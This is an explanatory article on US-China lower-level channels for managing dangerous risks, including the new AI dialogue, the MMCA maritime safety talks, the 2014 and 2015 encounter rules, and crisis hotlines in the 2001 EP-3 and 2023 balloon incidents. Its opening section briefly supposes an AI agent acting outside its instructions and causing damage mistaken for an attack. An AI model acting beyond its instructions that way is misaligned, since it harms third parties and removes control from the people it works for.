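# US-China talks on AI risk below the level of the presidents

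## What talks below the level of the presidents are and who conducts them

The presidents of the United States and China met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and those summits drew most of the attention. The two countries also have an older and larger set of lower-level contacts on dangerous subjects. Naval officers review near-collisions at sea, defence officials have a telephone line between their ministries, diplomats compare views on nuclear weapons, and scholars and retired generals meet off the record. A sub-leader channel is any regular or standing contact of this kind run by people below the two presidents. Artificial intelligence is the newest subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to talks on AI. They also plan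 a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

Officials and experts worry about several AI risks. Someone with bad intentions could use a model to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that worry about AI grew in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, which showed a new level of skill at cyberattack. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, could act outside its instructions and cause damage that the other government might mistake for a deliberate attack. Armed forces could also let machines make decisions in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised a milder concern in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime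 pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### Kinds of channel

A hotline is a dedicated line or agreed contact point for urgent messages between the two governments or militaries, though someone may not always be there to answer. A 2022 review of US-China crisis management by the research organisation Crisis Group described the 2008 Defense Telephone Link as a secure line for calls that the two defence ministries schedule in advance.

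In a periodic consultation, the same offices meet at intervals to discuss a standing subject. Officers of the two militaries do this almost every year under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which covers safety at sea and in the air. A working group has a narrower job, often to prepare a text or a procedure. A special envoy is one trusted person who carries messages outside the usual offices. According to Wu's *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (2021), the Chinese diplomat Liu Huaqiu served as a secret liaison with the George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton administrations after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials, recommends a similar "non-conversation" channel between one or two well-connected people on each side. According to the manual, whose information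 is current to August 2026, no such channel exists.

Military talks often aim for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as advance notice or agreed conduct that lower the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting forces. In 2014 the two governments agreed on two such measures, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Both are nonbinding, and neither led to the withdrawal of ships or aircraft from the Western Pacific.

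Diplomats also classify channels by how official they are. Track 1 means talks between governments. In Track 1.5, experts talk with officials who attend in a private capacity. Track 2 is for private experts only. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs such meetings, gives a US-China nuclear dialogue held from 2004 to 2019 as its example of Track 1.5. The first formal Track 2 series between the two countries began in September 1984 and ended in 2002, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Historic First*.

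Pacific Forum (2024), the research institute that ran the nuclear dialogue in its later years, acknowledges that the borders between the tracks are blurry and that specialists disagree over them. That dialogue was unofficial in the sense that no participant could bind a government, but both governments followed the discussions. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, paid for almost all of it. One of the two Chinese partner institutes was affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and the other with the Foreign Ministry. Philanthropies also fund dialogues. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists several Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues to which the organisation made or advised on grants.

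### What a channel can and cannot do

Working-level talks are meetings of officials or officers who prepare and carry out policy but cannot change it on their own authority. A channel needs increasing authority to pass a message, explain a policy, draft a text and commit a government, and most channels stop well short of the last. In USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication*, Michael Swaine, a China specialist who has led crisis simulations with Chinese participants for more than 15 years, writes that people in official (Track 1) talks arrive with a mandate to defend existing policy. They clarify it, correct some misperceptions and try to learn what the other side thinks, but they rarely try to solve problems in an open-ended way. He adds that military officers lack the authority to discuss the wider policies that cause the underlying problems.

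The information gained from talks is valuable in itself. At an event that Chow covered, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that AI talks would give Washington a view of where China is going, including its failures and weak points. Beijing would presumably learn the same about the US, which is one reason each side guards what it tells the other.

Private experts can go further in discussion than officials because what they say doesn't bind their governments. For example, American and Chinese participants in Track 2 meetings have agreed on crisis guidelines such as keeping direct lines of communication open and escalating slowly. Officials then raised many of the same guidelines in a Track 1 working group on crisis communication, but the two governments have still not reached a final agreement there, according to the Quincy Institute manual.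 The manual draws largely on the simulations that Swaine led, so it and his USIP essay are closer to one source than two.

Track 2 participants can also pass warnings to governments. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), they told the Pentagon in 2020 that Beijing feared an American attack, which allowed officials to reassure Beijing through government channels.

### Who speaks for Washington

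The National Security Council staff in the White House coordinates the departments and prepares options for the president. The State Department runs the embassy in Beijing and conducts ordinary diplomacy. The Department of Defense talks with the PLA, and its dialogues pair officials by rank. In the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, for instance, a US deputy assistant secretary of defense meets the deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation.

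The Treasury is a less obvious participant, involved because it leads trade talks with China. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"). Bessent has said that he expects them to cover the testing of advanced models and human judgement over the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither man runs his country's military, so other departments will have to carry out anything they agree on weapons.

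American teams also change, because a new president appoints new people to the senior posts in all these departments. The incoming officials may not know about their predecessors' understandings or may not want them. A former US defence official told Crisis Group that in late 2020 the two militaries agreed to link their separate dialogues in one system that could better withstand political shocks. The administration left office in January 2021, and more than a year later Crisis Group could not tell whether Beijing fully supported the plan. Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on from one administration to the next.

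### Who speaks for Beijing

In China the Communist Party ranks above the ministries, and an American who looks only at job titles can easily misjudge who matters. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, sets the direction of foreign policy. Its office ranked below the Foreign Ministry in the 1980s. According to Wu, successive leaders raised it until it ranked above the ministry and also coordinated the foreign contacts of other ministries and the armed forces. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Wang Yi as both foreign minister and director of the commission's office. It also lists him as a member of the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people.

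Cabestan (2022), in a statement to a US congressional commission, thought that China's Foreign Ministry prepares decisions, the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission finalises them, and the Politburo's inner Standing Committee "probably" just endorses them. Sun (2022) stressed to the same US commission that Xi makes the key decisions himself. The two accounts are compatible, but outsiders have inferred much of both.

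China also has a National Security Commission but, according to the Quincy Institute manual, it does not prepare foreign policy options as the US National Security Council does. The manual describes it as a way for the Party to control security, which is defined very broadly and includes many domestic matters. The nearest counterpart to a US national security adviser is therefore the head of the foreign affairs office.

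The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces, and the defence minister may not be a member. Defence Minister Dong Jun was not a member in 2024, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* concluded that he had no real decision-making power. In 2021 Washington wanted Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to speak with a vice chairman of the commission, but Beijing offered its defence minister and took the American request as a slight. Austin had no contact with any Chinese counterpart until April 2022, which Crisis Group attributes partly to the dispute over rank.

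### Why a Chinese official often waits for instructions

An American official's request for a call on the Defense Telephone Link goes to the Office for International Military Cooperation, which must approve it, rather than directly to the office of the person he wants to reach. According to the Quincy Institute manual, reports of an incident at sea would go from the frontline unit to one of five theatre commands, then to that same office, and then to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The senior Party official there probably decides whether Xi hears of it. In simulations, Chinese players then asked who was to blame, whether the event could have been an accident, and how close to Chinese territory it had happened. Lower-ranking officers cannot safely say anything until the leadership has decided on its position.

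A junior official also has personal reasons to keep quiet. Freeman and McFarland note that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of acting under foreign influence. Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, adds in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that nobody wants to take bad news to their superiors.

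The Jamestown Foundation analysis instead treats the silence as deliberate, arguing that Beijing answers when it fears escalation and stays silent when it does not. If procedure causes the delay, a new text-based line could help, because a junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it, an idea that Freeman and McFarland take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. If Beijing is choosing silence to show displeasure, better equipment will change little. Both causes probably contribute, but outsiders cannot measure how much each one does. The Quincy Institute manual calls the Chinese process "only dimly understood", and its simulations used scholars, former officials and retired officers, whose behaviour may not match that of people in office. The manual's informants also report a recent push within the Chinese system for earlier contact.

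### The usual life of a channel

Most channels start at a summit. Crisis Group traces most of the existing military mechanisms to two summits, between Clinton and Jiang Zemin in 1998 and between Barack Obama and Xi in 2014. Often the summit is an attempt to repair relations after a crisis. Talks on the 1998 presidential phone link, for example, began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The presidents give a mandate, officials hold a first meeting, and if nothing goes wrong the meetings become routine.

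Both governments suspend channels, Beijing more often, usually in protest at something outside the channel's subject. The two joint staffs held their first dialogue in November 2017, and Beijing cancelled the second in 2018 because Washington had imposed sanctions on the PLA over its purchase of Russian arms. Crisis Group quotes a description of cancelled meetings as "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool", but cancelling them stops contact during periods of tension, when it would be most useful. Other channels lapse. When Crisis Group wrote, the Defense Consultative Talks, once the senior defence dialogue, had not met since 2014, and American critics had lost patience with Chinese delegates who read out talking points.

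Suspended talks tend to resume once tensions ease. A Crisis Communications Working Group first met in October 2020. Beijing suspended military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. What appears to be the same group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue is at an earlier stage, with its second round planned for 27 November.

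The channels that bear most on the AI talks, in order of their start, are these:

| Start | Channel | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Periodic consultation |
| April 1998 | Presidential telephone link | Hotline |
| 2004 | Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue | Track 1.5 |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Hotline |
| 2014 | Rules for encounters and notice of major military activities | Confidence-building measures |
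| 2016 | Line for cybercrime and related issues | Hotline |
| 2019 | Expert dialogues on AI and security | Track 2 |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Working group |
| 2023 | Official talks on nuclear arms control | Track 1 |
| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | Track 1 |
| September 2024 | Call between theatre commanders | Military-to-military call |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and AI incident channel | Track 1 talks and planned hotline |

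## Military talks on safety at sea and in the air since 1998

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has run, with breaks, for 28 years, longer than any other channel that bears on the AI talks. US Defense Secretary William Cohen and Chinese Defence Minister Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), does little more than set up meetings.

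The two countries take turns hosting the main meeting, which is held once a year and lasts two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes officers who serve at sea and civilians from the defence and foreign ministries. Both sides must accept every agenda item. The agreement lists search and rescue, the signals ships should use when they meet, and how to interpret the international rules against collisions as possible topics. Specialists can meet in working groups, and the two sides can agree to hold a special meeting about a specific concern. At the end of a meeting, the heads of delegation sign a summary that they may release, and the rest stays confidential.

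The agreement has no rules on how captains or pilots should behave. A government that cannot attend a meeting only has to give written notice.

*U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, from UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, describes the MMCA as part of a larger American effort to resolve a legal dispute. The two governments disagree about what foreign armed forces may do in China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea reaching up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in which China controls fishing and minerals. They still disagreed in 2026.

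The sessions are practical and resemble accident reviews more than negotiations. The Americans who met the Chinese delegation in Honolulu in November 2025 came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard (Heraldez, 2025, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*). The officers went through what the Chinese navy called "typical cases" of encounters between their forces, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. They also review how both sides have followed the 2014 conduct rules over the past year and choose topics for the next working group.

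### The Soviet precedent

The United States had already signed a different kind of agreement with the Soviet Union, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, at the Moscow summit of 1972. In the late 1960s, ships of the two navies had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The comparison below draws on the text of the MMCA and on summaries by the Federation of American Scientists and by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*.

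| | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | MMCA, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of ships | Keep clear of collision, stay out of the other side's formations, no simulated attacks | No rules |
| Conduct of aircraft | Great caution near the other side's ships and aircraft, no aerobatics over ships | No rules |
| Surveillance | Ships that watch the other side keep a safe distance | Not mentioned |
| Advance notice | Usually three to five days for actions that endanger ships or aircraft | None |
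| After an incident | Information goes through naval attachés | A special meeting, if both sides agree |
| Annual meeting | Reviews how the two sides have carried out the rules | Discusses whatever both sides accept |

In 1985 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though he didn't give a count. Other things had also changed between the US and Soviet navies since then. Still, he served in an administration that had little wish to praise Moscow.

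The line about surveillance helps explain why the Soviet talks went so quickly. The American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world and neither expected the other to stop, so their staffs only had to agree on how to do it safely. But American forces operate off China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate off America's, so a rule that makes surveillance safer mostly benefits the United States.

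Some American writers opposed copying the 1972 agreement for other reasons. A piece on UNCLOS Debate argues that most Chinese harassment of US ships comes from law enforcement vessels and civilian boats such as fishing trawlers, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. It also argues that a Cold War instrument would frame the relationship wrongly, and that China's record gives little reason to trust its promises. The point about civilian boats is the hardest to answer, because although a 1973 protocol protected civilian ships from simulated attacks, the rules require no specific action of non-military ships, according to a Department of the Navy instruction.

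### The rules of 2014 and 2015

Dangerous encounters continued after 1998, including the collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, found it hard to say whether the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) was working satisfactorily. The two militaries got their first shared rules of conduct from a multilateral text, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which New Zealand had proposed in 1994, according to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou 2014). CUES sets common signals and manoeuvres for naval ships and aircraft that meet by chance. Under the code, they should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars.

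At a regional naval symposium in 2012, China was the only country to reject the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Le Mière (2014) reports that a Chinese admiral later explained that the word "code" had sounded legally binding. China hosted the symposium in Qingdao in 2014, and on 22 April all 21 members adopted the code as an explicitly non-binding text. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that the code covers only naval vessels and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement.

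The two bilateral memorandums followed in November 2014. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America Department of Defense* (2014) gives the full text of the first, on notice of major military activities. One annex covers briefings on policy papers, strategies and speeches, and the other covers invitations to observe exercises, which the host should send at least eight weeks ahead. Despite the memorandum's title, neither annex provides for notice of missile tests or large deployments. Washington pressed for notice of missile launches, and some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither side accepted the other's request.

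The second memorandum sets rules of behaviour for encounters. Its preamble links it to the MMCA, the binding international collision regulations and CUES (U.S. Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, 2014). The rules at first covered only encounters between ships, although Washington had been alarmed in August 2014 when a Chinese fighter intercepted a US Navy patrol plane over the South China Sea. China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the memorandum a step forward but expected further incidents because the text did not address the two countries' fundamental differences. The two countries added an annex on air encounters in September 2015. The Chinese official signed it on the 15th and the American on the 18th, according to Vera Files' *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war*.

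Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two militaries follow these texts, because compliance is voluntary and the yearly assessments are confidential. Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser made this point in *In Confidence Will We Know If US China CBMs Are Working*, published by AMTI, a maritime research project in Washington. They thought both features had probably made agreement possible. They also thought the best available test was whether either government publicised a dangerous encounter, which would mean the rules were not working as intended.

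### The suspension of August 2022 and the return

Beijing's protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 reached beyond the military talks. On 5 August China's Foreign Ministry announced that it was stopping eight kinds of contact with the United States. It cancelled three military channels:

- talks between theatre commanders
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks
- the MMCA meetings

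It also suspended five civilian ones:

- cooperation on returning illegal migrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- cooperation against transnational crime
- cooperation against illegal drugs
- talks on climate change

Beijing stopped the MMCA meetings over Taiwan but did not end the agreement, which would have taken three months' written notice, so the meetings were easy to restart. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The meetings continued, with some delay, during the 2025 dispute over tariffs. American and Chinese officers met in April of that year, in the first working-level military talks of Donald Trump's second term, and again in November. The disputes over Taiwan and tariffs are too few to prove a rule,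 but they suggest that the subject of a dispute matters more to the channel's survival than the general level of tension.

The most recent session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. According to UDN, the Pentagon's policy office sent representatives along with the usual commands. Beijing did not disclose who attended for China. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should constructively manage the differences they cannot yet resolve. The officers in Shanghai reviewed the year's record under the 2014 rules and agreed on topics for 2027. Chinese statements presented the session as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. With that backing, the channel is secure for as long as the presidents get on, but its record since 2024 is little guide to how it would fare in another crisis over Taiwan.

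### Did the talks make encounters safer?

The U.S. Department of Defense counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of US aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, according to its *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet*, a summary of its yearly report on Chinese military power. It also counted around 100 further instances of risky behaviour over the same period. In remarks republished by the 315th Airlift Wing, Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, said there had been more such intercepts in those two years than in the previous decade.

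The Pentagon also released declassified images and details of 15 incidents. In a separate incident on 3 June 2023, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one, according to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*. The rules of 2014 and 2015 had failed the test that Rapp-Hooper and Glaser had proposed.

One of the two parties compiled these figures, using its own idea of what counts as risky, partly to put pressure on the other. The published totals also don't include a count of US flights, so a reader cannot tell whether intercepts became more dangerous or just more frequent because there were more flights to intercept. Still, the photographs make the pattern hard to dismiss entirely.

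In its 2024 report, the US Department of Defense said that China's military had made fewer risky intercepts since late 2023. CBS News noted that the decline coincided with an increase in diplomatic and military contact, but that China still made flights the US military considered unsafe.

The dates don't support crediting the MMCA meetings with the fall in intercepts. Intercepts began to surge in autumn 2021, most of a year before Beijing suspended the meetings, and began to fall in late 2023, some months before the meetings resumed. If the meetings were the main cause, each change should have followed the suspension or resumption.

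A likelier explanation is that the Chinese leadership wanted calmer relations and ordered both changes. Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to restore military contacts, at about the time the intercepts declined. Ratner had described the risky behaviour as a pattern across regions and across land, sea and air. Conduct that widespread looks more like policy than the recklessness of a few pilots, and leaders can reverse a policy by order. The talks may still have helped, because once commanders want fewer close passes, crews can use shared rules to judge proper distances and signals, and can learn from reviews of particular cases where they went wrong. The public evidence cannot separate that contribution from the effect of the political decision, and the two defence ministries have not released the confidential assessments that might.

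### Safer operations or fewer of them

The United States and China have never agreed on what problem the talks should solve. The United States wants its forces to operate near China's coast without accidents, while China wants them to operate there less.

The United States argues that, under international law, every state may sail, fly and gather information beyond the 12 nautical miles of a country's territorial sea, and that a coastal state's rights over fish and minerals give it no authority over foreign warships. The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but accepts most of its rules as customary law. It takes no side on who owns the disputed islands and reefs of the South China Sea.

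American officials also worry that if the US Navy flew fewer missions because Chinese pilots had made them dangerous, intimidation would have worked and Beijing would have a reason to use it again. They also worry about how the Philippines, which accuses China of dangerous manoeuvres and water cannon attacks, would interpret a retreat. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, said in August 2026 that some actors use "false claims of legitimacy" to justify coercion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Top U.S. admiral warns against coercion, says no nation will dominate Indo-Pacific* (2026). He described the American presence as a deterrent to China. On this view, safety is a separate question from the American presence and a much easier one, because two navies can disagree about everything else and still want their crews to come home, as the Americans and Soviets did.

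Beijing objects to the presence of US ships and aircraft near China at all. In a statement carried by Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the Chinese navy opposed "close-in reconnaissance" and any action that harms China's security "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight". A patrol plane off the Chinese coast can collect information about radars and submarines that the United States would use in a war over Taiwan. China also claims some of the waters as its own. Beijing therefore sees the missions themselves as the source of danger, and canceling them as the obvious way to remove it.

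Chinese officials distrust rules that only make encounters safer. If American crews know that an intercept will be orderly, each mission carries less risk and the United States can fly more of them. Signing detailed rules for these encounters might also make China appear to consent to the operations. Chinese officials have compared safety arrangements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver, and Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* takes its title from that comparison.

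Safety rules probably do little to encourage American operations, because the United States flies these missions for intelligence and deterrence and did so when they were more dangerous. China's conduct also suggests that it does not think the rules mainly help the United States, since it signed the 2014 and 2015 rules and sends officers to review them every year. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question, which would have to include the number of missions before and after 2014.

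The weaker claim, that the risk of an accident is useful to Beijing if it makes Washington more cautious, is harder to dismiss. Fully effective safety rules would remove that risk, and Washington offers nothing in return because it regards its operations as a right and will not trade them. The officers who attend the MMCA talks can improve how encounters are handled, but they cannot decide how many occur.

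The public statements after the meetings reflect this division. After the officers met in Hawaii in May 2026, the American command said they had discussed reducing "unsafe and unprofessional encounters", according to Telegraph India's *China, US military officials meet in Hawaii, stress need for communication*. The Chinese navy agreed that communication helps frontline troops avoid misjudgements, but repeated its objection to the American operations, as it had after the November 2025 session. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) includes no such objection in its account of the Shanghai session. Perhaps Beijing left it out because the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen that week.

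## Crisis telephone lines and the calls that went unanswered

Officers at MMCA meetings usually review an encounter months after it happened. But in the first hours after a collision, a government needs to find out who survived, explain what it thinks happened and stop its commanders from making things worse. The United States and China have set up several lines for urgent contact since 1998. In the two best-known tests, in 2001 and 2023, the Americans did not get the conversation they asked for.

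### The lines and their use

According to War on the Rocks, an American defence commentary site, the first line dates to 1998, when the two foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between the presidents. Bill Clinton said it would make it easier to "confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022).

American defence officials proposed a military line in the early 2000s. The Pentagon announced an agreement on the Defense Telephone Link on 29 February 2008, a few months after President George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The first test, that April, was a brief call in which Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his counterpart on a promotion (Baker 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*). The first operational use came by the end of May, apparently in connection with the Sichuan earthquake (Garamone 2008,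 *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*). The two militaries added video in 2015. Pacific Forum found that they used the link regularly but only for routine business. Apparently nobody used it when the PLA seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016.

More specialised contacts followed, including a line for cybercrime in 2016 and, according to The Washington Times (2020), a "space hotline" for avoiding satellite collisions. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo and the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command held the first call between theatre commanders, by video. These officers command the ships and aircraft that meet at sea, while the Defense Telephone Link runs through the ministries. But this was a single arranged call rather than a standing line, and The Watch, a US military magazine, quotes a judgement that the military talks of 2024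 and 2025 did not give the two sides a reliable link for a crisis.

### How to place a call

The USC US-China Institute reproduces the procedure for crisis calls, which the two defence ministries added to their 2014 memorandum on major military activities. The side that wants a call sends a written proposal. It lists the caller, the intended recipient, the reason for the call, a main and an alternative time, and whether the call will use voice, video or an ordinary unsecured line. The proposal should normally arrive 48 hours ahead, but a crisis call needs no notice.

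The side that receives a proposal for a call should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. In Beijing, the Office for International Military Cooperation is responsible for replying. If the person named is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone more junior. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal.

All of this is voluntary, and the procedure allows a refusal. Twenty-four hours is also a long time when an aircraft is missing. USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict* defines a hotline as a shared understanding that when one side calls, the other will answer. By that stricter definition, the Defense Telephone Link is closer to a system for scheduling calls than to a hotline.

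The two ministries were supposed to review every proposed call at the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks to learn why some had failed. Beijing cancelled those talks in August 2022, six months before the balloon crisis.

### April 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The badly damaged American plane, with 24 people on board, landed at 9:33 at a Chinese naval airfield on the island, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). In their last message, the crew said they had landed and were okay.

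Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador and a retired admiral, was out with friends when the embassy reached him. Twenty-five years later, he told The Wire China (2026) that the Foreign Ministry had not been accepting calls. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for Asia, recalled in an oral history (ADST 2016) that by noon CNN was leading its broadcasts with the story and the ministry still had not replied to the embassy's request for a meeting. At 3 pm the US Pacific Command put its own account online. Tang Jiaxuan, then China's foreign minister, complains in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang 2009) that the account did not mention the Chinese pilot.

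Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong met Prueher that evening. Johnson puts the meeting at 7 pm, while Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about 9 pm, so the wait was between ten and twelve hours. Zhou blamed the American plane for the collision. Beijing made its first public statement about 13 hours after the crash.

The Foreign Ministry had said that American officials could see the crew on the second day, but the officers on Hainan refused. Neal Sealock, the US defence attaché, met the crew at around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after they had landed. Johnson concluded that a promise from the Foreign Ministry did not necessarily bind the military.

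On 4 April President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America. Johnson recalls that the whole process "virtually stopped" because the leadership had not delegated it. Tang writes that Jiang had put Hu Jintao, then vice president, in charge, and that Zhou and Prueher held eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April. Both may be right if the diplomats kept working on the wording but needed Jiang to settle it. When Prueher suspected that the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his views correctly, he turned to two men close to Jiang whom he had already invited for tea. On 11 April Beijing accepted a letter saying that Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. The crew flew home the next day.

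The three-year-old presidential link played no part. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the CIA, said in the second half of The Wire China's history (2026) that the White House was frustrated because neither Jiang nor his foreign and defence ministers would get on the phone.

### February 2023

A Chinese balloon entered Alaskan airspace on 28 January 2023 and was over Montana by 1 February, according to Deccan Herald. Senior American officials made angry calls to their Chinese counterparts, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken cancelled a trip to China. CNN (2023) reported that Beijing expressed "regret" and said the balloon was a weather balloon blown off course.

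US fighters shot down the Chinese balloon off South Carolina on Saturday 4 February, at about 2:39 pm according to WSB-TV. It was then 3:39 on Sunday morning in Beijing. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, but Wei declined. Austin had wanted to explain the action quickly and ease tensions, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

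The Pentagon made the refusal public on 7 February. Its spokesman, Pat Ryder, said the two countries needed open lines of communication to manage their relationship responsibly. China's defence ministry confirmed and defended the refusal two days later. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that by using force against a civilian airship, Washington had failed to create the "due atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk (Mo, *China rejects US call for phone talks*, 2023). The ministry also said the shootdown violated international practice and set a bad precedent (AFP, *China confirms it refused US call over 'irresponsible' balloon shootdown*, 2023).

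Both defence ministries described this as a request and a refusal. If Beijing replied in writing within 24 hours, it followed the agreed procedure. Some accounts say instead that nobody picked up the telephone. The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* describes phones ringing in empty rooms for several hours, which resembles an earlier remark about previous uses of the hotline by Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy. South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments* quotes that remark.

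The two defence chiefs did not speak directly again until 16 April 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For First Time Since 2022, Austin Talks to China’s Defense Minister*.

### Why Beijing did not talk

The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the leadership has decided what they should say. Most of the evidence from 2001 supports this. Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, later attended a seminar in Beijing where Chinese participants confirmed that they "just hadn't figured out what to do". He also learned there that Hainan had sent Beijing five differing reports of the collision, from the navy, the army, the governor and others. Tang concedes nothing to the American side in his memoir, but he describes the same procedure, in which the central leadership set the line and Zhou then met Prueher to deliver it.

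Ordinary disorganisation made the delay worse. Chinese government offices largely closed on Sundays, American officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, 2001), and Johnson believed the Foreign Ministry had no round-the-clock operations centre. Chinese diplomats may also have lacked the facts. According to Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, most analysts at the time thought the PLA controlled what the leaders heard about the collision. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, remembers that some Chinese diplomats looked shocked when Prueher explained why their version of the collision was physically impossible.

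Lack of authority explains the refused call in 2023 less well. The balloon had been over North America for a week, and Beijing already had a public position on it. An official woken at four in the morning might still have needed instructions about the shootdown, but the ministry had five days to say so or offer a later call, and it defended the refusal instead.

That fits the view that Beijing uses silence as a signal. Mike Chinoy, writing in The Wire China (2023), describes hotlines as a "gift" that Beijing grants for good behaviour and takes away as a punishment. Tan came close to saying the same in his statement about the wrong atmosphere. The refusal also did Beijing little harm, because nobody had died and the balloon was already in the sea. In 2001, silence put Beijing at a disadvantage, because the American account of the collision went out hours before the Chinese one. If Beijing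 had chosen silence as a tactic then, it would probably have used the time to publish its own account. Chinese censors were also removing calls for attacks on American diplomatic buildings, according to Wilder, which suggests that Jiang wanted to contain the dispute.

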